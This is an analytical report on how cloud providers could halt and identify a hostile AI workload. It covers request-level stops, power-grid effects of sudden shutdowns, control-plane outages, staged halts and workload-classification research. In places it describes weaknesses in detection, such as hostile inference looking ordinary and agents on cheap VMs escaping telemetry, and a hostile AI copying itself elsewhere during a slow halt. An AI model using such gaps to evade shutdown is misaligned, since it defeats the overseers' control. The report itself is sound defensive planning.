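The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the GPUs have to read the model's weights from memory, which takes about as long for a few dozen requests as for one. The server therefore processes many requests together in a batch. Early systems kept each batch together until its longest answer was complete. Most servers now use continuous batching, which replaces finished requests with waiting ones after every step.

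Requests in a batch use the same weights, but the server keeps a separate key-value cache for each one, which stores intermediate results for the tokens so far. To drop a request, the server leaves it out of the next step and frees the memory its cache occupied. Serving programs such as vLLM already do this when a user closes the connection halfway through an answer, so the operator only needs a way to trigger the existing mechanism.

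Suppose a server is processing a batch of 32 requests, two of them from a hostile agent. Each step takes 40 milliseconds and produces one token per request, so a 500-token answer takes 20 seconds. The server can drop the two hostile requests within about 40 milliseconds. If each request's cache takes up 2 gigabytes, this frees 4 gigabytes. Two waiting requests can then start, and the customers who sent the other 30 notice nothing.

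If the operator kills the serving process instead, those 30 customers lose their unfinished answers and the server has to reload the model. Loading 400 gigabytes of weights from storage that delivers 5 gigabytes per second takes 80 seconds, and starting the software might take another 40. In those two minutes the server would have completed 192 answers, only two of them for the hostile agent. If a model is split across several GPUs, killing the process on one GPU has much the same effect, because every step needs all of them.

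Killing the process might not stop the hostile requests. Large services run many copies of a model, and the software that distributes requests may resend interrupted ones to another copy. That would spare innocent customers most of the delay, but it would also resend the hostile requests.

Dropping a request stops only one answer, so the operator also has to revoke the agent's key to the model. This doesn't help if the model itself is hostile, because every request then goes to that model.

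Only the company running the server can drop individual requests. If that company rents its GPUs, the cloud provider sees one large process in a VM and can stop either all 32 requests or none. A cloud provider that runs the model as its own service can drop individual requests, just as an AI company can.

### When a large job stops at once

Even if the software separates tenants perfectly, they still share an electricity supply. Halting one eight-GPU server removes roughly 10 kilowatts of load, which is negligible for a data center. But a very large training job, running on 100,000 GPUs that each draw a kilowatt, uses 100 megawatts, and a sudden halt could remove nearly all of that load within seconds.

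Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA studied how such jobs affect the power supply. GPUs draw close to their maximum power while they calculate, and may fall close to idle while they exchange results. Because they all do this together, the load of a large job can swing by tens or hundreds of megawatts. In a power trace from a real job, the swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Turbine shafts and long transmission lines have some natural frequencies close to these, so repeated swings could cause oscillations that build up and damage equipment.

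The trace recorded normal training, not an emergency stop. A stop resembles the downward half of one of these swings, except that the load doesn't come back. Generators are then producing more energy than customers are using, and NVIDIA says such sudden changes can cause voltage spikes or sags for others on the grid. Utilities may therefore limit how quickly a data center can reduce its load. If the limit were 1 megawatt per second, the provider would need 100 seconds to shed 100 megawatts.

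Stopping the servers in small groups would not help much with a training job. Once the first group stops, the others finish their current step and wait for results that never arrive, probably drawing much less power. Staggering works better for a model that is answering requests, because the provider can shut down one copy after another. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) notes that answering requests doesn't produce the repeated power swings that training does.

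Choukse and colleagues tested or simulated three remedies. The most useful for a halt is power smoothing, a feature of NVIDIA's GB200 chips. The operator sets a minimum power level, a delay and a maximum rate of decrease. When the GPU's work ends, the chip keeps drawing the minimum power for the length of the delay, then lowers it no faster than the set rate. The researchers showed this on real hardware with the minimum at 65 percent of the chip's rated power.

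With power smoothing, the provider can stop the hostile program immediately and let the electrical load fall slowly, because the chips keep burning power after the program stops. For the 100-megawatt job, with the minimum set to 90 percent, the highest setting available, the load would drop by roughly 10 megawatts at once. The other 90 would fall at 1 megawatt per second, taking 90 seconds. This would waste just over one megawatt-hour of electricity, which might cost $100.

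Smoothing increases energy use more during normal training, by 10.5 percent in a simulation with the 90 percent setting. The feature also wears out, and estimates of its lifetime differ. Choukse and colleagues expected it to be reasonable compared with a GPU's usual five years, but Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* gives a lifetime of only one to two years, depending on use. A provider might use the feature only to stop jobs, which would wear it out far more slowly. The provider would also have to prevent a hostile tenant from changing the settings, since the tenant's software can program them too.

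The second remedy, a program called Firefly, fills the gaps in a job's power use with extra calculations. It slowed the main job by less than 5 percent, but it is a poor fit for a hostile tenant. In most clouds the customer's VM controls the GPUs directly, so the provider needs the customer's help to run Firefly. It also relies on MPS, so a fault in Firefly can crash the customer's job.

Batteries or capacitors in each rack are the third option, and they waste much less energy. They work well for the short power swings during training, but absorbing a large job's complete shutdown would take far more capacity. Choukse and colleagues doubt that the extra capacity is worth buying for such a rare event. They recommend combining rack storage with smoothing on the GPUs, which would handle the start and end of a job.

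### Disturbing other tenants through the power supply

A tenant might also disturb the power supply on purpose. Ji, Pan and Xu (2026), in *Bit2Watt*, studied whether a tenant with no special access could do this just by varying how hard its GPUs work. The concern is greatest where much of the electricity comes from solar panels and batteries, because these feed the grid through electronic inverters, which lack the heavy spinning parts that steady a conventional generator.

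The most alarming results come from Ji and colleagues' simulation of a 1-megawatt local power system that drew 90 percent of its supply from such sources, with 1,000 GPUs under the attacker's control. Distortion of the current reached 46.8 percent, compared with a recommended limit of 13 percent, and disturbances grew instead of fading. That could trip protective equipment and shut down other tenants' servers. In a separate simulation of the European transmission network, a disturbance to 2 percent of the load caused cascading failures that cut off about 81 percent of it.

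These figures are for a worst case. In the local simulation, all 1,000 GPUs changed their power use in perfect unison, which is hard to achieve in practice. The hardware test used six GPUs on a system of about 8 kilowatts. The servers' power supplies absorbed much of the fastest variation, but some of the disturbance reached the backup power unit in a slower form. The ripple in that unit's internal voltage rose from 0.45 to 2.82 percent, above the recommended limit. The test shows that a tenant can disturb equipment it shares with others, but it is much less certain that one could cause an outage in a large commercial data center, with its filters and batteries.

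Bit2Watt does show that a hypervisor doesn't isolate everything tenants share. Ji and colleagues found that routine monitoring detects this behaviour poorly, because most tools average power over periods too long to reveal it. Dedicated sensors on the power lines detected it much better. The researchers also recommend energy storage, better filtering, and checks for suspicious patterns of GPU use.

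### Stopping gradually or at once

A provider without power smoothing may have to choose between stopping a large job immediately and keeping it running while the grid operator prepares. Let *h* be the harm the job can do per second, *t* the delay in seconds, *q* the probability that a sudden stop causes an outage, and *B* the loss to bystanders if it does. Waiting is better when

*ht* < *qB*.

Suppose an outage would do 50 units of harm to bystanders, on the scale used earlier, and a sudden stop has a 2 percent chance of causing one. The expected harm from stopping suddenly is then 1 unit. If the AI would do 100 units of harm spread evenly over a day, waiting 100 seconds allows about 0.12 units, so the provider should wait. If it would do the same harm in an hour, the same wait allows about 2.8 units, so the provider should stop it at once.

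The provider can make waiting safer by first cutting the job's outside connections, as in an ordinary halt, while leaving the links between the job's GPUs in place so that they keep training and drawing power. This helps little if the AI can already reach the provider's management systems from inside, in which case even a 100-second wait may be too long.

An immediate stop is also better when the job is disturbing the power supply. In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida set off oscillations across the grid, with a driving force of about 200 megawatts, which ended only when operators took the unit out of service. A tenant behaving like the one in the Bit2Watt simulation would use only about a quarter of a megawatt. Cutting that load suddenly would do very little harm, while any delay would leave the neighbours' equipment exposed to the disturbance for longer.

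## Who else loses service when one account is halted?

Halting one account can cause an outage for other customers even if the provider stops only the machines it meant to stop and doesn't disturb anyone else's hardware or power supply. Other customers may depend on the halted account, perhaps without knowing it. They also all depend on the control plane, which a large or hurried halt could overload.

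### The suspension of Railway

Railway is a company that runs other people's software. A developer gives it the code for a website, and Railway finds a machine for the site, connects it to the internet and keeps it running. More than three million users run about 10 million services and databases there, according to TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026). Railway rents machines from Google Cloud and AWS and also has its own, called Railway Metal.

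On May 19, 2026, Google Cloud suspended Railway's account by mistake. TechRadar reports that Google had found a surge of abuse, mostly cryptocurrency mining, and that an automated sweep also suspended other accounts. Railway says Google did not contact customers beforehand, but TechRadar learned that Google had already warned affected users.

As a halt, the suspension seems to have worked cleanly. Railway's machines at Google stopped, and neither company mentioned any damage to other tenants on the same hardware. Google restored Railway's access within 20 minutes of the first alarm, but the outage lasted about eight hours. These are the main steps in the timeline that Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, published for Railway:

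| Time (UTC) | Since first alarm | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 22:10 | – | Railway's monitoring detects failures |
| 22:19 | 9 min | Engineers discover the suspension |
| 22:29 | 19 min | Google restores access, but machines are still stopped and disks inaccessible |
| 22:35 | 25 min | Services on AWS and Railway Metal start to become unreachable |
| 23:54 | 1 h 44 min | All disks are ready, but the network is still down |
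| 01:30 | 3 h 20 min | Machines at Google begin to recover |
| 01:38 | 3 h 28 min | The network carries traffic again |
| 04:00 | 5 h 50 min | Railway's dashboard and API work again |
| 06:14 | 8 h 4 min | Engineers move from repair to monitoring |

Khanduri and De Arkland date the suspension itself to 22:20, which is after the first alarm, so it probably happened a little before 22:10.

The outage spread to AWS and Railway Metal because of how Railway directs traffic. A visitor's request first reaches an edge proxy, which passes it to the server running the site. The proxy finds that server using a table of routes, which it gets from Railway's network control plane and stores in a temporary cache. The control plane ran on Google Cloud, so after the suspension the proxies could use only their cached tables. When those expired, visitors received "not found" errors, even though the sites were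 still running. At the worst point, nobody could reach any workload on Railway in any region.

Railway ran its network control plane in several of Google's zones, which are groups of data centers that should fail independently, and its engineers had tested that it could lose several machines without users noticing. But one account owned all the copies. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* points out that spreading a service over zones and regions protects it from equipment failures but not from the provider suspending the account.

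Recovery was slow because the disks, machines and network each had to come back separately. Railway also held back new deployments to keep queued work from overwhelming its systems. Then GitHub, which stores many developers' code, began limiting Railway's repeated requests because there were so many, and some users could not log in. InfoQ reports that Railway's customers also could not fetch their database backups during the outage, because they needed the dashboard or the API.

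Slow recovery raises the level of suspicion needed to justify a halt. Under the earlier estimate, an innocent tenant lost 2 units from an hour's pause, so a suspicion of about 3 percent was enough. Railway lost service for roughly 25 times as long as its suspension lasted. If an hour's pause takes eight hours to recover from, the tenant's loss is closer to 16 units. With the harm prevented still at 100 and the loss to bystanders at 1, the threshold (*B* + *T*)/(*H* + *T*) becomes 17/116, or about 15 percent. If the tenant's own customers, who count as bystanders, lose another 29 units, the threshold becomes 46/116, or about 40 percent.

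Freezing the VMs in memory would probably have sped up recovery, because Railway's machines and disks could have resumed where they left off. But it would not have prevented the wider outage if the freeze had lasted longer than the cached routes.

### Why Google could not see who depended on Railway

Google could see Railway's machines, disks, bills and volume of traffic. It had no good way to tell from these that proxy servers in another company's data center needed a table of routes from one of those machines. A request for the table looked to Google like any other outside connection. Railway's software determined how long the proxies could keep working without a new copy.

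A large bill is some indication that halting an account could affect others. Railway reportedly spends an eight-figure sum with Google each year, so an engineer looking at its account would have known that it was important. But an account with almost no machines may also do work for many other tenants. SSLMate, a small firm that manages website security certificates, uses Google Cloud almost entirely to connect to its customers' own Google Cloud accounts, where it publishes the records they need to obtain certificates. According to agwa.name's *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (2025), Google suspended SSLMate's access without notice in 2024 and again on two consecutive Fridays in 2025.

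Dependencies can also run through several companies. Many websites rely on Cloudflare for security and fast delivery, and many of Cloudflare's products rely on a storage service called Workers KV. In June 2025, another provider's cloud that held part of this storage failed, and about 90 percent of requests to Workers KV failed too. ThousandEyes, which monitors internet outages, traced the cause to Google Cloud. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) reports that the outage lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes and that every request to Cloudflare's service for running AI models failed. A company could therefore lose its AI service because of a fault at Google even if it had never been a Google customer.

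Cloudflare also lost an emergency control during the outage. Its WARP software routes traffic from employees' devices through Cloudflare's network, and administrators have an emergency override to disconnect those devices. The override was unavailable because it needed Workers KV. A cloud provider should check that its tools for halting a workload don't depend on the services it might have to halt.

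### When the hostile AI is a platform's customer

If a hostile AI ran on a platform like Railway, Google might notice suspicious traffic from one of the platform's VMs. That VM could be running programs for dozens of the platform's customers. If Google stopped it, all of those customers would lose service, at least briefly. The platform's orchestrator would then restart the programs elsewhere, including the hostile one, possibly on AWS, where Google has no control.

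Suspending the whole platform could be even worse, because it might cut off millions of people without stopping the AI. The workloads on AWS and Railway Metal kept running throughout the May outage. A website needs incoming requests to be useful, but an agent that only makes outgoing connections might have kept working.

The AI might also supply a service, such as answering support questions for hundreds of firms. Halting it would then interrupt their support even if the provider stopped nothing else. A small example of such an interruption occurred on February 27, 2026, when Google Cloud changed the settings of a safety filter that all its Gemini models use (Google Cloud, 2026). The filter became overloaded, and requests to the models failed at higher rates for almost two hours. The failure also affected Google's products for building chatbots and helping call-center staff, and the AI agent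 that handles Google Cloud's own customer support.

A provider could reduce this harm by keeping another model ready to take over the requests. Customers would get somewhat different answers, and the provider would pay for the spare capacity. An older version of the same model would be the easiest replacement, but a poor choice if it might have the same fault.

### Three control-plane failures

The control plane can cause a much wider outage than any single account can, because all customers use it. The following cases each began with a routine change or an automatic process, not an attack.

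On June 12, 2025, Google Cloud's control plane failed around the world. A program called Service Control checks each request to Google's cloud interfaces for things such as the customer's permission and quota. Two weeks earlier, engineers had added a new check to it, one region at a time, but no policy had yet caused the new code to run. Then an automatic update added a policy record with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control kept crashing and restarting in every region.

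Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and had disabled the faulty code in all regions within 40. Most regions then recovered, but in Iowa, one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded their database, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

The main Google Cloud disruption lasted three hours and also affected Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, according to TheNote's *Google Cloud Service Health Updates* (2025). Services at GitLab, a code-hosting company, were down or badly degraded for almost as long (*Incident Review*, 2025). Persona, which verifies people's identities for other companies, had an outage across its whole platform (*Widespread platform outage due to Google Cloud issues*, 2025).

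To block a hostile account from launching machines, a provider would probably make a similar change to a quota or policy record. It would want the block to reach every region within seconds, because the AI could try to start copies in any of them. A malformed record could spread just as quickly and block every customer. After the outage, Google promised to copy such records gradually and check for problems as it went. Doing so here would be safer but would give the AI more time in the regions updated last.

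Google also promised to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests still go through when a check breaks. This helps ordinary customers, but a hostile tenant might be able to launch machines again whenever the check blocking it breaks. This is another reason to freeze the account's credentials as well as block its launches.

OpenAI's outage on December 11, 2024 shows how engineers can lose access to the controls they need. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the company runs hundreds of Kubernetes clusters and had begun installing a new monitoring program on all of them. The program made every machine send resource-intensive requests to its cluster's control plane. The program caused no trouble in a test cluster, but in the largest clusters thousands of machines sent these requests at once and overwhelmed the control planes.

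OpenAI's running programs relied on the control planes to find each other's addresses. For up to 20 minutes the programs used cached addresses, which hid the damage while the installation continued on other clusters. All of OpenAI's services then failed or slowed down badly, and the last cluster recovered 4 hours and 22 minutes after the first customers noticed.

The engineers knew the cause almost immediately. They had to remove the monitoring program, but could only do so through the control planes it had overloaded. They shrank the clusters, blocked the network connections that carried the resource-intensive requests and added more control-plane servers. The first cluster recovered after 80 minutes.

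An urgent halt could create a similar overload. If stopping one VM and cleaning up its disks and network takes five requests, stopping 4,000 VMs takes 20,000. A control plane that handles 500 requests per second needs 40 seconds to process them. If the halting script sends them all at once, many will time out, and if it repeats each one three times, the total grows to 80,000. Programs usually guard against this by waiting a random time before retrying, and longer after each failure, which Service Control did not do in Iowa. The waiting might add a minute or two to a halt of this size.

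A hostile program might also survive an overload better than the services around it. Unlike OpenAI's services, it may not need to look up addresses inside the cluster, so it could keep running after the engineers had lost the ability to stop it. OpenAI promised to build an emergency route to its control planes that would work under heavy load. A provider would need such a route before attempting a large halt.

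OpenAI had a shorter outage on March 4, 2026. A circuit breaker, an automatic safety switch, had paused some of the systems that assign computing capacity to models. Meanwhile, other systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the circuit breaker released, all the queued changes ran at once and took many model servers out of service. OpenAI (2026) reports that errors and delays affected several models, including some of its GPT-5 series, and part of its Codex coding service for about 30 minutes.

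A provider that doesn't know where the hostile workload will reappear may pause automatic restarts and scaling across a whole region. This also pauses them for innocent customers, whose requests for more machines build up in a queue. Before ending the pause, the provider should discard the queued changes and work out new ones from the current state of the machines. Otherwise, it could overload the region or carry out an old instruction to restart the AI.

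The control plane may already be broken when a halt begins. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) explains that a policy change on February 2, 2026 blocked public access to storage that Microsoft's own systems needed for managing VMs. Customers in several regions then received errors when they tried to create, delete, start or stop VMs, according to the notice quoted in Starburst's *Several Galaxy accounts are having issues to start clusters on Azure* (2026). The disruption lasted more than 10 hours (Singal, 2026). A provider that had to halt an AI that evening might have needed to work directly on the physical servers. Blocking access to storage is also one of the steps in a halt, and it could cause a similar outage if it affected accounts it was never meant to cover, as Microsoft's policy did.

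### Halting in stages

The most common way to limit such failures is a staged rollout. Engineers make a change in a small part of the system, watch for problems, and then extend it. For a halt of 4,000 VMs, a provider might stop 40, then another 400, and then the rest. Waiting five minutes after each of the first two stages would add 10 minutes to the halt.

Five minutes is probably long enough to notice that the halt is crashing the control plane. Google's engineers were investigating the June 2025 failure within two minutes. But many hidden dependencies take longer to appear. Railway's cached routes didn't begin to expire until 25 minutes after the first alarm, and OpenAI's cached addresses lasted for up to 20. To catch such problems, the provider would have to wait perhaps half an hour after each stage, which adds an hour in total. The AI might realise what was happening when the first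 40 machines disappeared, and it could use that hour to copy itself elsewhere.

An ordinary halt cuts the network before stopping any machines, which avoids most of that risk. The provider can then stop the machines in stages. This would still benefit the control plane, and if bystanders reported an outage, the provider could reconnect machines that were still running. However, staging wouldn't help anyone who depended on the workload, because they would lose service as soon as the network went down, or when their caches expired.

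Software also needs to enforce the stages. On September 1, 2026, a technician at a Google data center in Iowa was supposed to help upgrade a set of routers over several days, one at a time, with checks in between. Because of a procedural error, the technician received the full list of replacements with no instruction to space them out, and unplugged every fiber path on the affected routers within 13 minutes. Some customers' machines were unreachable for hours. Google Cloud says warnings could not reach the technician in time, and it plans to finish moving this work to software that enforces the sequence.

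### Limits per region

A provider can also limit how many machines a halt may stop in each region per minute, so that a mistake or overload does less damage before somebody notices. Suppose the 4,000 VMs are spread evenly over 10 regions and the limit is 20 per minute in each. Halting all regions in parallel takes 20 minutes. Halting them one after another takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, but a serious error would probably show up in the first region and never reach the others. As a compromise, the provider could finish one region and then halt the other nine together, which takes 40 minutes.

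A limit on the total is useful too, because automated removals sometimes cover far more than anyone intended. In February 2026, Cloudflare ran a new cleanup job to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. The job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks before engineers stopped it (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). That was about a quarter of the blocks in the service, and the outage lasted six hours.

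Laravel, which runs a hosting platform, was one of the affected companies. Its customers' applications were working, but nobody could reach them. Laravel (2026) says that Cloudflare told customers they could restore their addresses themselves, but that Laravel's were locked until Cloudflare intervened. Cloudflare had written the cleanup job as part of a safety programme, to replace a manual process with a safer automatic one (Cloudflare, 2026). Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) argues that cleanup is always dangerous, since people can be fairly sure that something is unused and still be wrong.

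A halting tool could guard against this by comparing the number of machines it is about to stop with the number the engineer expects. If the engineer expects 40 and the tool finds 4,000, it should refuse to continue without a second person's approval. The comparison adds a few seconds when the numbers match.

The tool has to make the comparison immediately before it acts. On July 23, 2026, before isolating a network device in California for maintenance, Microsoft checked that one of two redundant paths would stay up. Its automation then isolated additional devices that the check had not covered. *Microsoft's Californian outage* (Cooter, 2026) reports that traffic could not enter or leave the region's facilities for about five hours.

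### Mapping dependencies in advance

A provider could map dependencies in advance by asking its larger customers which outside services depend on their accounts, how long those services can run without them, and whom to call in an emergency. An engineer could read the answers in a minute, so checking them would hardly delay a halt. The provider would have to keep the map up to date. Workers KV, for example, became more vulnerable shortly before its 2025 outage, when Cloudflare removed one of its storage providers during a redesign. A map from a few months earlier would have understated its risk.

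Customers may also misunderstand their own systems. Railway had tested how its control plane coped with losing machines, but that did not show what would happen if all of Google Cloud became unavailable. A better test is to cut the connection and wait until every cache has expired. Few customers would want their provider to do this while people are using their services, but they could do it themselves in a copy of the system. OpenAI has said it will test cutting the connection between its Kubernetes control planes and the programs they manage.

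A hostile tenant could abuse the map by claiming that a hospital depends on its workload. The provider could ask the hospital to confirm this in advance, but may not have time to check a new claim during an emergency.

### Letting the platform do it

If the hostile AI is one customer of a hosting platform, the platform's engineers are often better placed to stop it than the cloud provider. They know which program belongs to which customer, and they control the orchestrator that would restart it.

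In December 2025, attackers used a flaw in Next.js, a popular tool for building websites, to run a malicious program inside some Railway customers' services. *Incident Report* (Dunnagan and Chen, 2025) describes how engineers traced the program while it was running, studied a copy in isolation and found that it was mining cryptocurrency. They blocked the program, began removing the infected workloads and stopped customers from deploying vulnerable versions of Next.js. A cloud provider that could see only Railway's VMs would have struggled to target the program so precisely. Even so, the engineers needed 85 minutes from the first alarm to identify the program, and almost four hours to restore normal service across the platform.

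Platforms can also halt the wrong customers. On February 11, 2026, Railway introduced new abuse-detection rules that matched some legitimate programs, including databases, and shut them down. *Incident Report* (Over, 2026) puts the share of affected services at about 3 percent. This happened even though Railway had spent more than five hours on the rules, tested them in a dry run that stopped no programs, and introduced them in stages. Engineers noticed the shutdowns 14 minutes after the live rollout began, but the last affected service did not recover until almost four hours later.

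A cloud provider that leaves the halt to the platform therefore has to accept a delay, and the platform may still make a mistake. The provider could limit the delay by setting a deadline. For example, it might block the suspicious VM's outgoing traffic at once, give the platform 30 minutes to find and stop the hostile program, and suspend more of the platform's machines only if that fails. Google already uses a slower version of this for ordinary abuse. According to a Google help page, the owner of a flagged project receives an email explaining the problem and has a limited time to fix it.

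For this to work, the platform needs someone available at any hour, and the two companies need a way to reach each other that doesn't depend on the account in question. Railway complained that Google took nearly an hour to engage with it after the May suspension, according to TechRadar. The provider also has to trust the platform's operator. If the operator is a suspect, or the AI has taken over the operator's account, a 30-minute deadline only gives the suspect or the AI time to react, so the provider should halt the account itself.

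## Can the provider tell which workload is the hostile one?

A provider normally doesn't look at its customers' code or data, so it has to identify the hostile workload mostly from records it keeps for other purposes, such as billing and machine repair.

### What a provider can see

In 2024 Heim and colleagues listed the information that providers hold, drawing on privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers. The table below follows their list and adds a last column showing what each kind of information might reveal about a hostile AI.

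| Layer | Examples | Does the provider collect it? | Possible clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, address, payment card, IP addresses | Yes, but customers can falsify much of it | A stolen card or a link to a known suspect |
| Billing | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes, and customers can hardly alter it | Sudden growth, or enough chips for a large model |
| Cluster | Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes | Many machines working on one job |
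| Single machine | How busy its chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Whether a chip is training a model |
| Workload | Code, data, settings | Normally not | What the program is and what it does |

Identity records are only as reliable as the provider's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who is really behind an account. Heim and colleagues suggest copying a practice of banks, which sometimes commission intelligence reports on the people who ultimately own a high-risk customer. A provider could afford such reports for the few customers that rent thousands of AI chips, but could hardly afford them for everyone who rents one small VM.

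Billing records are more reliable because the provider measures what it supplies. They also set an upper limit on how much computing a customer can have done. Suppose a customer rents eight chips for 30 days, and each can perform 10^15 operations per second. Over that time, the chips can perform about 2 × 10^22 operations in total, roughly a five-thousandth of the 10^26 that the US government once used as its threshold for reporting large training runs. The provider can therefore tell, without looking at any code, that the customer didn't train a model of that size on these chips. The customer could still be running a hostile model that somebody else trained, since running a model takes far less computing than training one.

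Providers normally don't see code or data, so Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers could easily cut off an account but not a particular model. The researchers thought further technical work might change this.

### Telling training from other work

Since then, researchers have made more progress on workload classification, the narrower task of working out what kind of job a chip is doing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes it from measuring how much computing a job uses and from checking detailed properties of the job's code or data. Classification needs only outward signs, such as the number of chips and how they communicate.

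The classifiers that Heim and colleagues reviewed reached 95 percent accuracy on more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster, but the reviewers doubted that the result would carry over to a commercial cloud. Most of the MIT jobs were run by researchers on a few kinds of hardware, while cloud customers' software varies much more. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

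In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a much wider range of hardware. They made 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centers. The runs included training, inference (using a finished model to produce answers), scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already provide, such as temperature, power draw and memory use. They then fitted a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, to classify each 30-second window as training or not.

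The classifier was 98.2 percent accurate on runs that weren't used to fit it. It caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly labelled 3.06 percent of other work as training. Rahman and Tajdari also tested it on each of the nine GPU models in turn after fitting it on the other eight. Accuracy was at least 99.4 percent every time, which partly addresses the earlier concern about hardware. However, they chose and ran all the jobs themselves.

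An error rate of 3 percent produces many false alarms when a provider watches continuously. The windows overlapped, with a new one starting every 15 seconds, so a GPU that answers requests all day produces 5,760 of them. If the errors were spread evenly, about 176 of those windows would set off false alarms. The errors probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so that a few customers set off alarms constantly and most never do. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a cloud provider can require stronger evidence before the classifier raises an alarm, but the classifier would then miss more training.

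The readings in this experiment come from the chip's own software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a sensor around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of the current while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, including on AI models they had not used to fit it. A sensor like this could help a provider that no longer trusts its own management software, but someone would have to install and maintain one on every chip.

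Training is recognisable because it involves steps that inference doesn't. Both run data forward through the model to get an answer, but training then works backward to calculate how each weight should change, and updates the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the update stands out most. The chip probably spends much of this step waiting for its memory, so the current briefly becomes quieter.

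Large training runs may even be detectable from outside the building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power use of a whole facility and looked for the regular rhythm of training steps. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, their method found at least 96 percent of runs from two power readings a second, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. But a meter for the whole building can't show which tenant is responsible, so the provider would still need measurements closer to the machines.

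Another approach is to check whether a chip is doing the work its user declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of one H200 GPU for 23.4 hours. Kimpson fitted a detector only to the declared work, which was inference and idling, so it needed no examples of forbidden work. The detector raised an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows looked unlike the declared work. During a day of testing, it detected all 188 episodes of training mixed in with the inference, typically three seconds after the training began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

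That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The method also needs a complete and honest recording of the declared work. When the recording covered only a model generating text, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time.

Most cloud customers don't declare what they run, and their work changes from week to week. The approach would suit a large AI company that has set aside a cluster for a single purpose. If an AI inside that company secretly trained a new model on chips meant for answering customers' requests, a check like Kimpson's might reveal it. But a hostile AI that only answered requests on those chips would match the declared use.

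### Why hostile inference looks ordinary

A model does much the same calculations whether it is planning an attack or a holiday. A given model takes about the same time and uses about the same power to generate a 500-token answer on any subject. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has no category for hostile work, and temperature and power readings probably couldn't define one.

Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception. They use only some of their weights for each token, and which ones they use depends on the text. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from the pattern of weights used. But a provider that did this would face the same privacy objections as one that read its customers' text directly.

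A hostile AI might stand out by how much inference it runs. For example, a model searching software for security flaws does better when it can make many attempts. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether a provider could look for bursts of heavy inference, and finds it uncertain whether they are, or will remain, unusual enough to notice. Security companies also search software for flaws, to fix them, and their inference use would look much the same.

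*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that even training and inference may become harder to tell apart by their signatures as the two kinds of work become more alike. It also notes that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference.

None of these methods helps when the hostile AI is an agent on a cheap VM that calls a model running elsewhere. The VM has no AI chip to measure. The provider sees a small program that sends and receives text over the internet, as many web services do.

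Reading what customers ask their models would be far more informative. A provider that offers models as a service could screen conversations automatically and keep only those with strong signs of a particular misuse, such as work on a dangerous pathogen. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes this option but questions whether monitoring at the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. The screening would also cover only the models the provider serves, so a tenant who rents bare chips could run any model unscreened.

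### Evidence from outside the workload

The best evidence of hostility usually comes from what the AI does to other people. Suppose a hospital finds an intruder in its network and reports the time of the connection and the address it came from. The provider looks up which VM had that address at that minute and which account owned the VM. It can then search its records for other machines under the same account and for the keys used to launch them. The exact time matters because providers reassign addresses, and a different customer may have the same one an hour later.

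This can narrow a million accounts to one in minutes, but the account's owner may be a victim too. In August 2016 Google warned CareSet, a healthcare research company, that one of its systems appeared to be attacking other organisations. CareSet had trouble understanding the warning, and after three days Google shut off the company's cloud services. *Here's Why Google Shut Down One of Its Cloud Customers* (Darrow, 2016) reports that CareSet's chief executive first blamed a faulty detector, then found that a configuration error had let outsiders misuse the company's systems. Google had correctly identified the source of the attack, but the shutdown took an innocent company's cloud services offline for a day.

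Other evidence comes from the AI's need for money and computing. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on signs that an AI has escaped human control, lists unusual bills, cryptocurrency payments, copies of weights in outside storage, and network traffic to companies that sell access to models. It describes such traces as the most promising way to detect an escaped AI, if investigators have access to the right data. A cloud provider holds some of this data, and banks, AI companies and other cloud providers hold the rest.

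Most of these clues are weak alone. Thousands of legitimate products send traffic to an AI company all day, and a sudden order for 64 GPUs could come from a thief or from a firm launching a new service. The clues become more useful when they conflict with what the provider knows about a customer. If a small online shop has used four VMs for two years, and one night its account orders 64 GPUs in a region it has never used and starts contacting hospitals, the provider should call the owner.

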